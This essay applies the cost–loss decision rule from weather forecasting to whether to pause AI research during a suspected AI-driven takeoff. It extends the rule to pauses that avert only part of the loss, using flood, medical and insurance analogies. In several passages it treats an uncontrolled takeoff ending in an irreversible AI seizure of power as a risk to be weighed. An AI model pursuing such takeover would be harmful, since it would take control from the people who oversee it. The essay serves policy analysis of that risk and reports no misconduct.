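# Partial protection in cost–loss models when an AI pause is leaky or temporary

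## The cost–loss rule and its assumption of full protection

The cost–loss model is a simple decision rule from meteorology that gives the probability of harm above which a costly precaution is worth taking. A fruit grower with a frost warning, a road authority expecting ice and a governor watching a hurricane all choose between a smaller, certain cost now and the risk of a larger loss later. In 2026, as AI systems did more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, people inside and outside the leading AI companies began to argue over whether to slow or halt that research before anyone could be sure where it led. The cost–loss model suits this choice in most respects, but its classic form assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, and a pause in AI development may prevent much less of it.

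### The table and the threshold

The model has one decision-maker, one harmful event and one precaution. The precaution costs C. If the event comes and the decision-maker has not taken the precaution, the loss is L. David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, lays out the four possible expenses in this way:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
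|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C | C |
| **Do not act** | L | 0 |

Acting costs the same in both columns, because the decision-maker has to pay before knowing which column applies. Now let p be the probability of the event. The expected expense of each choice is the average of its two cells, with the probabilities as weights:

- acting: p × C + (1 − p) × C = C
- not acting: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Acting is the cheaper choice when C < pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

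p > C/L

The cost–loss ratio, C/L, is the threshold probability, p* = C/L, above which acting has the lower expected expense. Below the threshold, accepting the risk is better, and at the threshold the two choices have the same expected expense. If C is larger than L, the threshold is above 1, so even a certain forecast could not justify the precaution.

Richardson quotes a cost–loss ratio of 0.125 for road gritting, from a 2001 study by Thornes and Stephenson. At that ratio, if gritting a town's roads costs 1 unit a night, a night of ice on untreated roads costs 8. Over a hundred nights with a 20% forecast chance of ice, gritting every night costs 100 units, while never gritting leads to about 20 nights of ice on untreated roads and costs about 160. Over a hundred nights with a 10% chance, gritting still costs 100 but not gritting costs only about 80, so the town should leave the roads untreated.

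On the 20% nights, four trips out of five are unnecessary, but the policy still saves 60 units, because a low ratio makes it worth acting even when most alarms are false. Low ratios also seem to be common. The other figures Richardson collects are 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel that aircraft load.

### Where the model came from

The idea is older than the work usually credited with the formula. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* describes two papers, from 1919 and 1922, in which the Swedish meteorologist characterised forecast users by the ratio of their protection cost to the "risked value". Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the decision rule to Thompson and Brier, who showed in 1955 that it gives the lowest long-run expense to someone who faces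 the same choice repeatedly.

Allan Murphy began using the model to evaluate forecasts in 1966. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes his result that the average value of a probability forecast, over users with every cost–loss ratio between 0 and 1, equals the Brier skill score, a standard measure of forecasting skill. In 2000 Richardson applied the model to the European Centre's ensemble forecasts, which estimate a probability by running many simulations of the same weather. The model is still used, and *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) starts from the same four outcomes.

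These meteorologists mostly wanted to measure the value of a forecast. Assuming that the precaution always works simplified the arithmetic, and they rarely needed a more realistic assumption for that purpose. But for someone deciding whether to halt AI research, the precaution is as uncertain as the forecast.

### What the terms mean for a pause

Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies the cost–loss table to the fable. Running up the hill has a cost C, and staying at home while a wolf takes the sheep brings a loss L. The villagers should base their decision on the chance that this particular cry is true. A decision about an AI pause has the same structure, with ambiguous warning signs in place of the boy's cries.

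The event is a dangerous takeoff. In a takeoff, AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. A takeoff is dangerous if people can no longer understand or control what it produces. The action is a pause, which halts research that raises the capability of the most advanced systems but allows safety research and customer use to continue. The probability that the signs are genuine, meaning that a dangerous takeoff has begun, is p.

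Signs of a speed-up in AI progress have been hard to interpret. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new and higher trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. IFP added that even full automation of AI research might only keep the existing trend going, for instance if data ran short or progress on checkable tasks such as mathematics failed to carry over to messier ones. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. That is strong evidence of a speed-up, but it does not settle p, because the alarm is still false in the table's sense if developers can keep faster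 progress under control.

C is the cost of the pause, and most of it is the delay of AI's benefits. IFP lists these as economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view a delay would mean more deaths.

L is the average loss from an uncontrolled takeoff across the ways it could go, including those that end well by luck. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written several scenarios of AI takeoff, gives an illustrative figure of 75% in *How to pace the US frontier* for the chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in an irreversible seizure of power by AI. This probability belongs in L, where it scales down the loss from the full catastrophe, and not in p, which concerns only whether the takeoff has started. L does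 not have to be a sum of money. Palmer and Richardson count human suffering in the losses from a natural disaster, and the model requires only that someone can put the loss on the same scale as the cost.

Let the pause cost 5 and the uncontrolled takeoff 100, in whatever unit. The figures are illustrative, and only their ratio affects the decision.

| | Signs genuine (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) | Expected expense |
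|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **No pause** | 100 | 0 | 100p |

The threshold is p* = 5/100 = 5%. At a 3% chance that the signs are genuine, carrying on has an expected loss of 3 and pausing costs 5, so carrying on is better. At 10%, carrying on has an expected loss of 10, twice the cost of pausing, so pausing is better. Counting false alarms gives the same threshold. A needed pause saves 95, which is the loss of 100 less the cost of 5, and a needless pause wastes 5. One needed pause therefore offsets nineteen needless ones, so pausing breaks even when one pause in twenty is needed.

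This threshold is much lower than the one people tend to apply when they ask whether a takeoff is "really" happening. Carter notes that a forecaster who announces the likelier outcome is treating the users as if their cost–loss ratio were 0.5. Anyone who refuses to pause until a takeoff looks more likely than not likewise implicitly treats the pause as half as bad as the catastrophe. If C = 5, L = 100 and the probability is 40%, waiting has an expected expense of 40, compared with 5 for pausing.

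For two reasons, p is a weaker guide here than in weather forecasting. First, Richardson's derivation needs reliable probabilities, meaning that events with a 10% forecast happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes and correct them, but there is no record of past takeoffs, so p is a judgement on which informed people will disagree widely. Second, Carter's justification of the rule rests on long repetition. For a single decision the rule still picks the lower expected expense, but no later decisions will offset a bad result, and Richardson lists the user's indifference to risk among the model's limitations.

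### The proposals of 2026

Three proposals from 2026 describe what the action could involve. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to buy time but did not call for an immediate pause. In August the AI Futures Project proposed four measures for the United States. The simplest is a temporary halt to capability gains, which the government could impose by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for openly published safety research. A third measure allows AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious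 caps the risk each company may take, as estimated by outside assessors. Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

Of these measures, only the temporary halt is a full pause. Amodei wants developers to spend longer making each model safe, but says that pacing does not mean halting training. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legal speed limits on self-improvement. The cost–loss table can also include the milder measures, but each would have its own C and avert its own share of L.

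### What the upper left cell takes for granted

The model assumes full protection in a single cell, the one for acting when the event happens. The expense there is only C, as if no car ever skids when ice forms on a gritted road. For a pause, this entry relies on three assumptions, and there is reason to doubt each of them.

The rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss, which is doubtful even for some of the weather examples. Palmer and Richardson's governor can evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane, which saves the people but does not protect their houses. The people who propose slowing AI development do not claim full protection either. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, capping each company's risk, which slows development without halting it, could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, leaving more than half of the original risk. Any loss that remains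 despite acting has to be added to C in the cell for acting when the event occurs, which raises the threshold above C/L.

The cost–loss rule assumes that a loss, once averted, stays averted. This holds for a grower who protects blossom from Tuesday's frost, because that frost won't return. But when a pause on AI research ends, the same research can resume. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The protection then comes from what people get done during the delay. If they get little done, the pause incurs the cost C but mostly postpones the loss.

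The cost–loss rule assumes that whoever acts controls the danger. This holds for a road authority, which grits its own roads and only has to worry about ice on them. A company that pauses controls only its own models, and a government controls at most the companies within its reach, but a catastrophe could begin with a developer outside both. *Pacing the Frontier* says this matters in practice because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project still favours starting in the United States, but its case relies on an American lead over China that a halt would gradually use up.

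## How partial protection raises the probability needed to act

Flood forecasters cannot assume full protection, because a warning gives residents time to carry their belongings upstairs but does not keep the water out of the house. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, therefore divide the loss from a flood into two parts. Residents who respond to a warning can avert the avoidable loss, La, while the unavoidable loss, Lu, comes whatever they do. The whole loss is L = La + Lu, and the cost–loss table becomes:

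| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C + Lu | C |
| **Do not act** | La + Lu | 0 |

Only the upper left cell differs from the classic table. The expected expense is C + pLu for acting now and p(La + Lu) for not acting. Both include pLu, so the unavoidable loss does not affect the choice, however large it is. Acting has the lower expected expense when C < pLa.

The effectiveness of the action, f, is the fraction of the loss that it averts, La/L. Writing fL for La gives the rule for partial protection:

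p* = C/(fL)

This is the classic threshold, C/L, divided by f. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split for river-flow forecasts in Australia. *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria* (Ambühl, 2008), a report for the Swiss weather service, adds a residual loss λ to the upper left cell. Ambühl finds that a user should start to act where C/L = (1 − λ/L) × p. Since 1 − λ/L is the averted fraction f, his rule is the same as p* = C/(fL). He assumes λ is small compared with L, so the correction is slight for his users, but it could be large for a pause in AI research.

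Suppose that the pause in the running example still costs 5 but averts only half of the loss of 100.

| | Signs genuine (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) | Expected expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 5 + 50 = 55 | 5 | 5 + 50p |
| **No pause** | 100 | 0 | 100p |

The threshold is the pause's cost divided by the loss it prevents, 5/50 = 10%, which is twice the classic 5%. A 7% chance that the signs are genuine exceeds the classic threshold, but under partial protection pausing has an expected expense of 8.5, compared with 7 for carrying on. At 20%, pausing is better, with an expected expense of 15 compared with 20. A needed pause saves 45 and a needless one wastes 5, so one needed pause offsets nine needless ones, down from nineteen under full protection.

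| Effectiveness f | Loss averted | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 100% |
| below 0.05 | less than 5 | never act |

When f, the fraction of the loss a pause would avert, is close to 1, changes in it have little effect on the threshold. Lowering f from 1 to 0.75 raises the threshold by less than two percentage points, while lowering f from 0.25 to 0.1 raises it by thirty. A decision-maker therefore usually doesn't need to know whether a pause would avert all of the loss or three quarters of it, but the difference between a quarter and a tenth may change the decision.

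The same rule gives the minimum effectiveness needed at a given p, since acting is worthwhile if f > C/(pL). If a pause costs 5% of L and the chance of a genuine takeoff is 20%, the pause has to avert more than a quarter of the loss. Even if the takeoff is certain, it has to avert more than 5%. The classic probability threshold, C/L, is therefore also the minimum effectiveness, and an action that averts a smaller fraction of the loss is not worthwhile at any probability.

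In flood protection, f can be well below 1 even when nothing goes badly wrong. Verkade and Werner multiply the damage that a fully effective response could avert by four factors: the probability that the forecast comes in time, the share of residents who are available to respond, the share of available residents who respond, and the share of those responding who do so effectively. With the British government's targets for its flood agency, the product of these factors is about 0.5, which is what four factors of 84% each would give. The share of the whole loss that residents avert is lower still, because even a perfect response leaves some damage. The protection from a pause similarly depends on whether it begins in time, binds the developers who matter, holds them to it and reduces the danger while it lasts.

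### When a warning is worth nothing

A warning helps a decision-maker only if it can change what they do. If a pause would avert 3% of the loss, then pausing in a real takeoff costs 5 + 97 = 102, while carrying on costs 100. A decision-maker who knew for certain that the takeoff had begun would still carry on, so even a perfect warning would make no difference.

The value of a warning shrinks steadily as f falls towards 0.05. A 3% chance of a genuine takeoff is too low to justify a pause without further information. A perfect warning would allow a pause in exactly the cases that need one, and each such pause would save 100f − 5. The warning's expected value is therefore 0.03 × (100f − 5), which is 2.85 with full protection, 1.35 at f = 0.5, 0.15 at f = 0.1 and zero at f = 0.05.

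Real warning systems miss some events and raise false alarms, and partial protection means they must be more accurate to be worth following. Stephenson calculates how accurate a warning system must be before following it beats never acting. In his example, a hazard such as a freezing day occurs one day in thirty, and the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. If the precaution protects fully, the hit rate (the share of events that a warning precedes) must be at least 3.2 times the false alarm rate (the share of uneventful days with a warning). The same calculation requires a ratio of 7.25 if the precaution averts half of the loss, and 29 if it averts a fifth. As f falls toward a tenth, the minimum effectiveness in this example, the required ratio grows without limit.

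*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of severe flu seasons in the United States. One model gave a probability of 54.5% before the only severe season of the seven it covered, and no more than 38.5% before any other. A health authority whose preparations cost half of the loss would have a threshold of 50%, so it would have prepared only for the severe season, and the model would have been worth as much to it as a perfect forecast. This assumes, as Gerlee and colleagues do, that preparing averts the whole loss. If preparing averted 90% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%. The authority would then never have prepared, and the forecasts would have been worth nothing to it. Seven seasons are too few to judge the model, but the example shows that a small shortfall in protection can matter when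 the threshold is already close to the highest forecast.

For AI, this affects how much to spend on detecting a takeoff. Evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could greatly improve the estimate of p. But if a pause would avert a fraction of the loss smaller than C/L, their warnings would not help decide whether to pause, though they could help with other decisions, such as whether to tighten security.

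Better information also takes time, and the delay may reduce f, the share of the loss that a pause averts. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines the choice flood managers face between acting early on a poor forecast and taking less effective measures later. Suppose a pause costs 5 and a genuine takeoff, which has a 10% chance of happening, would cause a loss of 100. If an immediate pause would avert 80% of that loss, the expected expense is 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting until the signs are certain rules out a needless pause, but if a late pause averts only 30% of the loss, the expected expense is 0.1 × (5 + 70) = 7.5. Waiting is better only if the late pause would avert more than 35%.

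### Effectiveness against a catastrophe

A flood can do more or less damage, but an irreversible seizure of power by AI either happens or does not. A pause can only change its probability. Let P0 be the probability of catastrophe in a genuine takeoff without a pause, P1 the probability in a genuine takeoff with one, and V the value at stake. The average loss without a pause is L = P0 × V, and the average loss with one is P1 × V. The fraction averted is

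f = (P0V − P1V)/(P0V) = 1 − P1/P0

The AI Futures Project illustrates its cap on company risk with a fall from 75% to around 40%, so f is 1 − 40/75, or about 0.47. If such a measure cost 5 and L were 100, it would be worth taking at probabilities above about 11%.

Because f is a relative measure, it equals 0.5 whether the pause cuts risk from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. But for the same V, L is forty times larger in the first case. Substituting L = P0V into the threshold gives p* = C/[(P0 − P1)V], so the threshold depends on how many percentage points of risk the pause removes.

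Medical researchers call the same measure relative risk reduction (RRR). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as the harm of the treatment divided by RRR × M, where M is the risk of a bad outcome in an untreated patient who has the disease. With C for the harm, f for RRR and L for M, this is C/(fL).

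They also warn against counting the bad outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in M. Their example is a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a blood clot and at least six months of treatment. Of those on a placebo, 7.1% had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. The researchers use a 4.8% risk of major bleeding as the harm and count a bleed as being as bad as a clot, so the threshold is 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or 83%.

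The 83% threshold applies to the probability that the patient has the disease, meaning a tendency to form clots, and not to the 7.1% risk of another clot. The trial's patients had shown that tendency, so for them this probability was 100%. The doctor can therefore compare their risk of another clot directly with 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%, and treatment is worthwhile because 7.1% is higher. A doctor who compared 7.1% with 83% would count the risk of a clot twice and withhold a useful drug.

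It is also easy to compare the threshold for an AI pause with the wrong probability. Suppose that the signs have a 12% chance of being genuine and that an uncontrolled takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without a pause, the overall chance of catastrophe is 9%. With C = 5, L = 100 and f = 0.5, the threshold is 10%, and a pause is worthwhile because the 12% chance that the signs are genuine exceeds it. L already includes the 75% chance of catastrophe, so comparing the threshold with the 9% would count that chance twice and lead to the wrong decision to carry on.

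### When those who ignore a warning pay nothing

Verkade and Werner count residents who ignore a warning as a reason for lower effectiveness, while each warning still costs C. A different assumption about cost removes the effect on the threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, suppose that people act on a warning with probability q. Those who act pay C and avoid the loss. Those who ignore the warning pay nothing and remain exposed. The expected expense after a warning is

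qC + (1 − q)pL

If a fraction q of people respond to a warning, the expected cost per person is qC + (1 − q)pL. Issuing the warning is better than staying silent when this is less than pL. Subtracting (1 − q)pL from both sides leaves qC < qpL, and q cancels, so the threshold is C/L whether nine people in ten respond or only one. Low compliance reduces the warning's total benefit and total cost by the same proportion.

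The general point is that the threshold rises only if cost falls by less than protection does. If an imperfect measure costs a fraction k of the full price and averts a fraction f of the loss, then

p* = (k/f) × (C/L)

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, full protection | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Half the cost, half the protection | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |
| Full cost, half the protection | 5 | 50 | 10% |
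| A fifth of the cost, half the protection | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The last row shows that a partial measure can have a lower threshold than a complete one if it restricts only the most dangerous work.

Some failures of a pause resemble the second row. If a developer ignores the pause, customers keep the benefits of its research, so the pause costs less. But Roulston and Smith's users each risk only their own property, whereas a developer that ignores a pause could cause a catastrophe that also harms everyone who complied. A pause with half the cost might then provide much less than half the protection. Other failures belong in the third row. If every developer stops but makes no progress on safety in the meantime, the world bears the whole cost of the delay and may get little protection.

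Roulston and Smith find that poor compliance can raise the threshold if false alarms cause it. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters issue warnings, so warning at 5% gets a response from only one person in twenty. If forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold for a cost–loss ratio of 5% is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. This version assumes that people are very intolerant of false alarms. When the researchers assume that users are quite intolerant and that confident forecasts are rare, as they are for extreme events, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected expense. A needless AI pause could do similar damage by making developers less willing to join the next one. That damage is part of the cost of a false alarm,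 which may differ from the cost of a pause in a genuine takeoff.

### Different costs in a genuine takeoff and a false alarm

Let C1 be the cost of the pause if the takeoff is genuine and C0 its cost if the alarm is false.

| | Signs genuine | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | C1 + (1 − f)L | C0 |
| **No pause** | L | 0 |

In a genuine takeoff, pausing saves fL − C1. In a false alarm, it wastes C0. Pausing is better when p(fL − C1) > (1 − p)C0, which gives

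p* = C0/(C0 + fL − C1)

provided that fL is larger than C1. Richardson derives the same threshold from a table with four separate expenses, and he shows that the results on the value of forecasts carry over to this general case. When both costs equal C, they cancel in the denominator and the formula returns to C/(fL).

The two costs probably differ. In a real takeoff, AI is advancing faster, so each month of delay may postpone more cures and growth, which would make C1 larger than C0. In a false alarm, investigators might discover the mistake and end the pause early, which would lower C0, but lost goodwill among developers would raise it.

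The threshold is much more sensitive to C0, the cost of a needless pause, than to C1. With f = 0.5 and both costs at 5, it is 10%. Doubling C1 to 10 raises it to only 11%, but doubling C0 raises it to 18%. This is because when the probability is near 10%, about nine pauses in ten are needless. For the same reason, a pause that is easy to lift is worth starting on much weaker evidence. If quick checks cut C0 to 1 and C1 stays at 5, the threshold falls to about 2%. The minimum effectiveness is now C1/L, because no pause is needless when the takeoff is certain.

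Doctors have had this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published their threshold for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As Djulbegovic and colleagues set it out, B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The threshold is

1/(1 + B/H)

For a pause, B is fL − C1 and H is C0, and substituting them gives the formula above. With f = 0.5 and both costs at 5, B is 45 and H is 5, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), again 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, because the treatment is so toxic. Weakening a pause raises its threshold, moving it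 closer to the one for chemotherapy, even if the pause's cost stays the same, because B shrinks while H does not.

### Averaging an uncertain effectiveness

Nobody knows what f would be for an AI pause. For a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, only the average of f affects the threshold, provided it is the right average, because the expected loss averted is proportional to f.

Suppose a pause is equally likely to avert 90% or 10% of the loss. On average it averts 50%, and the threshold is 10%. The decision-maker has to choose before learning which kind of pause it will be, so the choice depends on the expected saving. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 5.6% and 50%, would wrongly give 28%.

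The average for f should cover only the worlds in which the takeoff is genuine, because there is no loss to avert in a false alarm. Similarly, a road authority studying how well salt prevents accidents should look at icy nights, because a whole-winter average would overstate the benefit if salt works less well in severe cold. A pause might also be easier to enforce in ordinary conditions than in a genuine takeoff, when developers have the most to gain by continuing. If observers expect a pause to hold back 80% of dangerous research in ordinary conditions but to avert only 30% of the loss in a genuine takeoff, the right f is 0.3 and the threshold is 17%, whereas using 0.8 would put it at about 6%. Using the figure for ordinary conditions could also make the threshold too high, since clear evidence of a takeoff might persuade reluctant developers to comply.

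Genuine takeoffs differ among themselves too, and the more dangerous ones should count for more. Take two kinds that are equally likely once a takeoff has begun, with a value at stake of 200:

| | Catastrophe without a pause | Catastrophe with a pause | Loss without a pause | Loss averted | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 20% | 4% | 40 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 64% | 160 | 32 | 0.2 |
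| Average | 50% | 34% | 100 | 32 | 0.32 |

The pause averts 32 out of an average loss of 100, so f is 0.32 and the threshold is about 16%. Using the plain average of 0.8 and 0.2 would give an f of 0.5 and a threshold of 10%, which is too low because it overweights the pause's success in the slow takeoff, where there was less to lose. Averaging the probabilities before applying f = 1 − P1/P0 gives the correct value, since 1 − 34/50 = 0.32.

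### Choosing how much to protect

So far the choice has been between one fixed pause and no pause. But many precautions come in degrees, and Gerlee and colleagues name a response that varies with the forecast as a natural extension of their yes-or-no model. A government could also set the AI Futures Project's minimum share of computing power for customers high or low.

With several options, a stronger measure is worth choosing over a milder one only if the extra loss it is expected to avert exceeds its extra cost. Suppose a milder measure costs 2 and averts a loss of 35, while a full pause costs 5 and averts a loss of 50.

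| Probability of a genuine takeoff | No measure | Milder measure | Full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | **4** | 4.6 | 7 |
| 12% | 12 | **9.8** | 11 |
| 30% | 30 | 21.5 | **20** |

The milder measure becomes worthwhile at a probability of 2/35, or about 6%. A full pause costs 3 more and averts 15 more, so it is better than the milder measure only above 3/15, or 20%. A full pause is better than doing nothing above 10%, but between 10% and 20% the milder measure is better still. Comparing a pause only with inaction can therefore lead to too strong a response.

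If the decision-maker can spend any amount x, the expected expense is x + p(1 − f(x))L, where p is the probability of the loss L and f(x) is the fraction of it averted. Spending should continue until one more unit reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit, which happens when p × L × f′(x) = 1. Suppose that L is 100 and each additional 5 units of spending halves the remaining loss. The best amount is zero below a probability of about 7%, 2.4 at 10%, 7.4 at 20% and 14 at 50%. A fixed pause that costs 5 and averts half of the loss has a threshold of 10%, so a decision-maker who can adjust the amount starts spending at a lower probability and spends more than 5 when the probability is high enough.

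This pattern depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of spending averts the same amount of loss, the decision-maker should spend either nothing or the maximum, and the threshold is the same at every scale, as in Roulston and Smith's model of compliance. If the first units avert very little, for example because a slight slowdown gives developers no real time for safety work, a half-measure may be the worst choice.

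Laugesen and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst treats a graded decision as a yes-or-no one. They used river-flow forecasts for a catchment in the southern Murray–Darling Basin in Australia and let spending on protection vary with each forecast. For users whose protection was expensive relative to the damage it could avert, the yes-or-no version gave misleading estimates of the value of forecasts more than a week ahead. A weak pause also has a high cost relative to the damage it could avert, fL, so modelling the decision as a simple choice between pausing and carrying on is likely to be least reliable where protection is poor.

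## Smaller losses, failed protection and attitudes to risk

A pause that averts half of the expected loss could make every catastrophe half as bad, or it could prevent half of the catastrophes and do nothing about the rest. In their 1972 model of how people manage risk, Ehrlich and Becker called spending that reduces the size of a loss self-insurance, and spending that reduces its probability self-protection. A sprinkler system is self-insurance because it limits the damage once a fire has started, while a burglar alarm is self-protection because it makes a burglary less likely.

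An AI pause is mostly self-protection, since it mainly changes the probability of a catastrophe. Protection that sometimes fails completely also counts as self-protection. If a pause prevents catastrophe in half of the takeoffs that would otherwise end in one, it halves the probability of the loss and leaves its size unchanged.

### The same average with a worse worst case

Suppose again that a pause costs 5 and an uncontrolled takeoff causes a loss of 100. One kind of pause always halves the loss, and another prevents all of it half the time.

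| | Signs genuine | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 100 | 0 |
| **Pause that halves the loss** | 55 | 5 |
| **Pause that fails half the time** | 5 or 105, equally likely | 5 |

In a genuine takeoff, both pauses have an average expense of 55, so both have a threshold of C/(fL), or 10%. Someone who minimises expected expense needs to know only f.

Someone averse to risk would rather lose 55 for certain than face an even chance of losing 5 or 105. The worst outcome of the unreliable pause is also worse than that of doing nothing, because the decision-maker bears the losses from both the pause and the catastrophe.

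How much this matters depends on how close the loss comes to ruin. Suppose the decision-maker minds every halving of their wealth equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. The thresholds are then:

| Starting wealth | Pause that halves the loss | Pause that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 10% |
| 120 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 106 | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| 105.5 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 105.2 | 2.1% | never act |

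With a wealth of 120, risk aversion lowers both thresholds, because losing 100 is much more than twenty times as bad as losing 5. But as wealth falls towards 105, a failed pause would leave almost nothing, so the threshold for the unreliable pause rises again. If takeoff is certain, someone with 105.2 keeps 5.2 without a pause, while pausing gives an even chance of keeping 100.2 or 0.2. They prefer the guaranteed 5.2, so they would never choose the unreliable pause.

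### Why cautious people may protect themselves less

Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more cautious people do not necessarily spend more on reducing the chance of a loss. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) illustrates why with someone who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 cuts that chance to 35%.

The spending changes the person's possible wealth from 100 or 200 to 70 or 170, and makes the better outcome more likely. Average wealth stays at 135, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, does not change. Whether the person accepts depends on how much they mind the worst outcome falling from 100 to 70. Someone with logarithmic utility would decline, even though they are averse to risk.

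Peter also describes a partial solution to the puzzle. In 1999, Jullien and colleagues found that greater risk aversion increases self-protection if the probability of the loss is low enough. When the loss is unlikely, people mostly pay for protection in cases where they don't suffer the loss and can best afford the payment. When it is likely, they often pay and still suffer the loss. The cut-off is hard to test because it depends on the preferences of the people compared, but the result suggests that greater risk aversion usually favours a pause when the danger is unlikely and a failed pause would not be ruinous.

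Even with self-insurance, more risk-averse people can be better off spending less if the equipment is unreliable. *Reliability of Risk Management* (Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1991) calculates how much someone with a wealth of 4 should spend against a 20% chance of losing 2. If the equipment always works, more risk-averse people should spend more. If it has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of failing completely, the best amount falls once risk aversion is high enough, because spending less improves the worst outcome. Briys and colleagues admit that this reversal needs more risk aversion than people seem to have. Similarly, the reversal in the table of thresholds appears only when a failed pause would leave the decision-maker with almost nothing.

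### Insurance that may not pay

People dislike unreliable protection much more than ordinary risk aversion can explain. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky introduced probabilistic insurance, a cheaper policy that might not pay a valid claim. In their version, the insurer refunded the premium if it did not pay. People found the policy unattractive, although expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, implies that if the policy is cheap enough, a risk-averse person should prefer it to full cover.

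In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Wakker, Thaler and Tversky dropped the refund, which makes the policy more like a pause, since nobody refunds the cost of a failed pause. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house that would cost $125,000 to replace and had a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover, but only $500 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay. With logarithmic utility, someone willing to pay $700 for the first policy should pay about $693 for the second. The median student's $500 was also less than the second policy's average payout of about $619 a year.

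For the same 1% risk, 144 students also cut the price they would pay for car insurance from $100 to $70, and 75 money managers cut what they would pay to insure an international investment from $1,000 to $750. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty risk-averse utility functions, some of them extreme, and none justified a reduction of more than 1.4%. Their questions were hypothetical, but *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020) used real money with 181 participants and also found that willingness to pay dropped sharply as the risk of non-payment rose.

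One of the surveys compared a smaller loss directly with failed protection. In it, 57 business students in Chicago considered two insurance policies with the same average payout. The first always paid 99% of a claim, and the second had a 99% chance of paying all of it. As a share of what they would pay for full cover, the median price the students would pay was 95% for the first policy and 50% for the second.

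Wakker and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weight people give to small probabilities. A formula for this weighting, fitted to earlier experiments, predicts that a 1% risk of non-payment would reduce the price by about a quarter, close to what most of the surveys found.

Policymakers may also discount an AI pause heavily once its supporters admit that it could fail. For someone minimising expected expense, a 1% chance of complete failure raises the threshold in the running example from 5% to 5.05%. Discounting the pause as much as the Stanford students discounted their fire insurance would raise the threshold to 7%.

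### When nothing matters after the loss

Wakker and colleagues' estimate of a fair discount assumes that the loss is not ruinous. Human extinction is the most ruinous loss possible, but it also removes the reason to dislike a failed pause, because an expense of 105 is worse than one of 100 only if someone survives to bear the extra 5.

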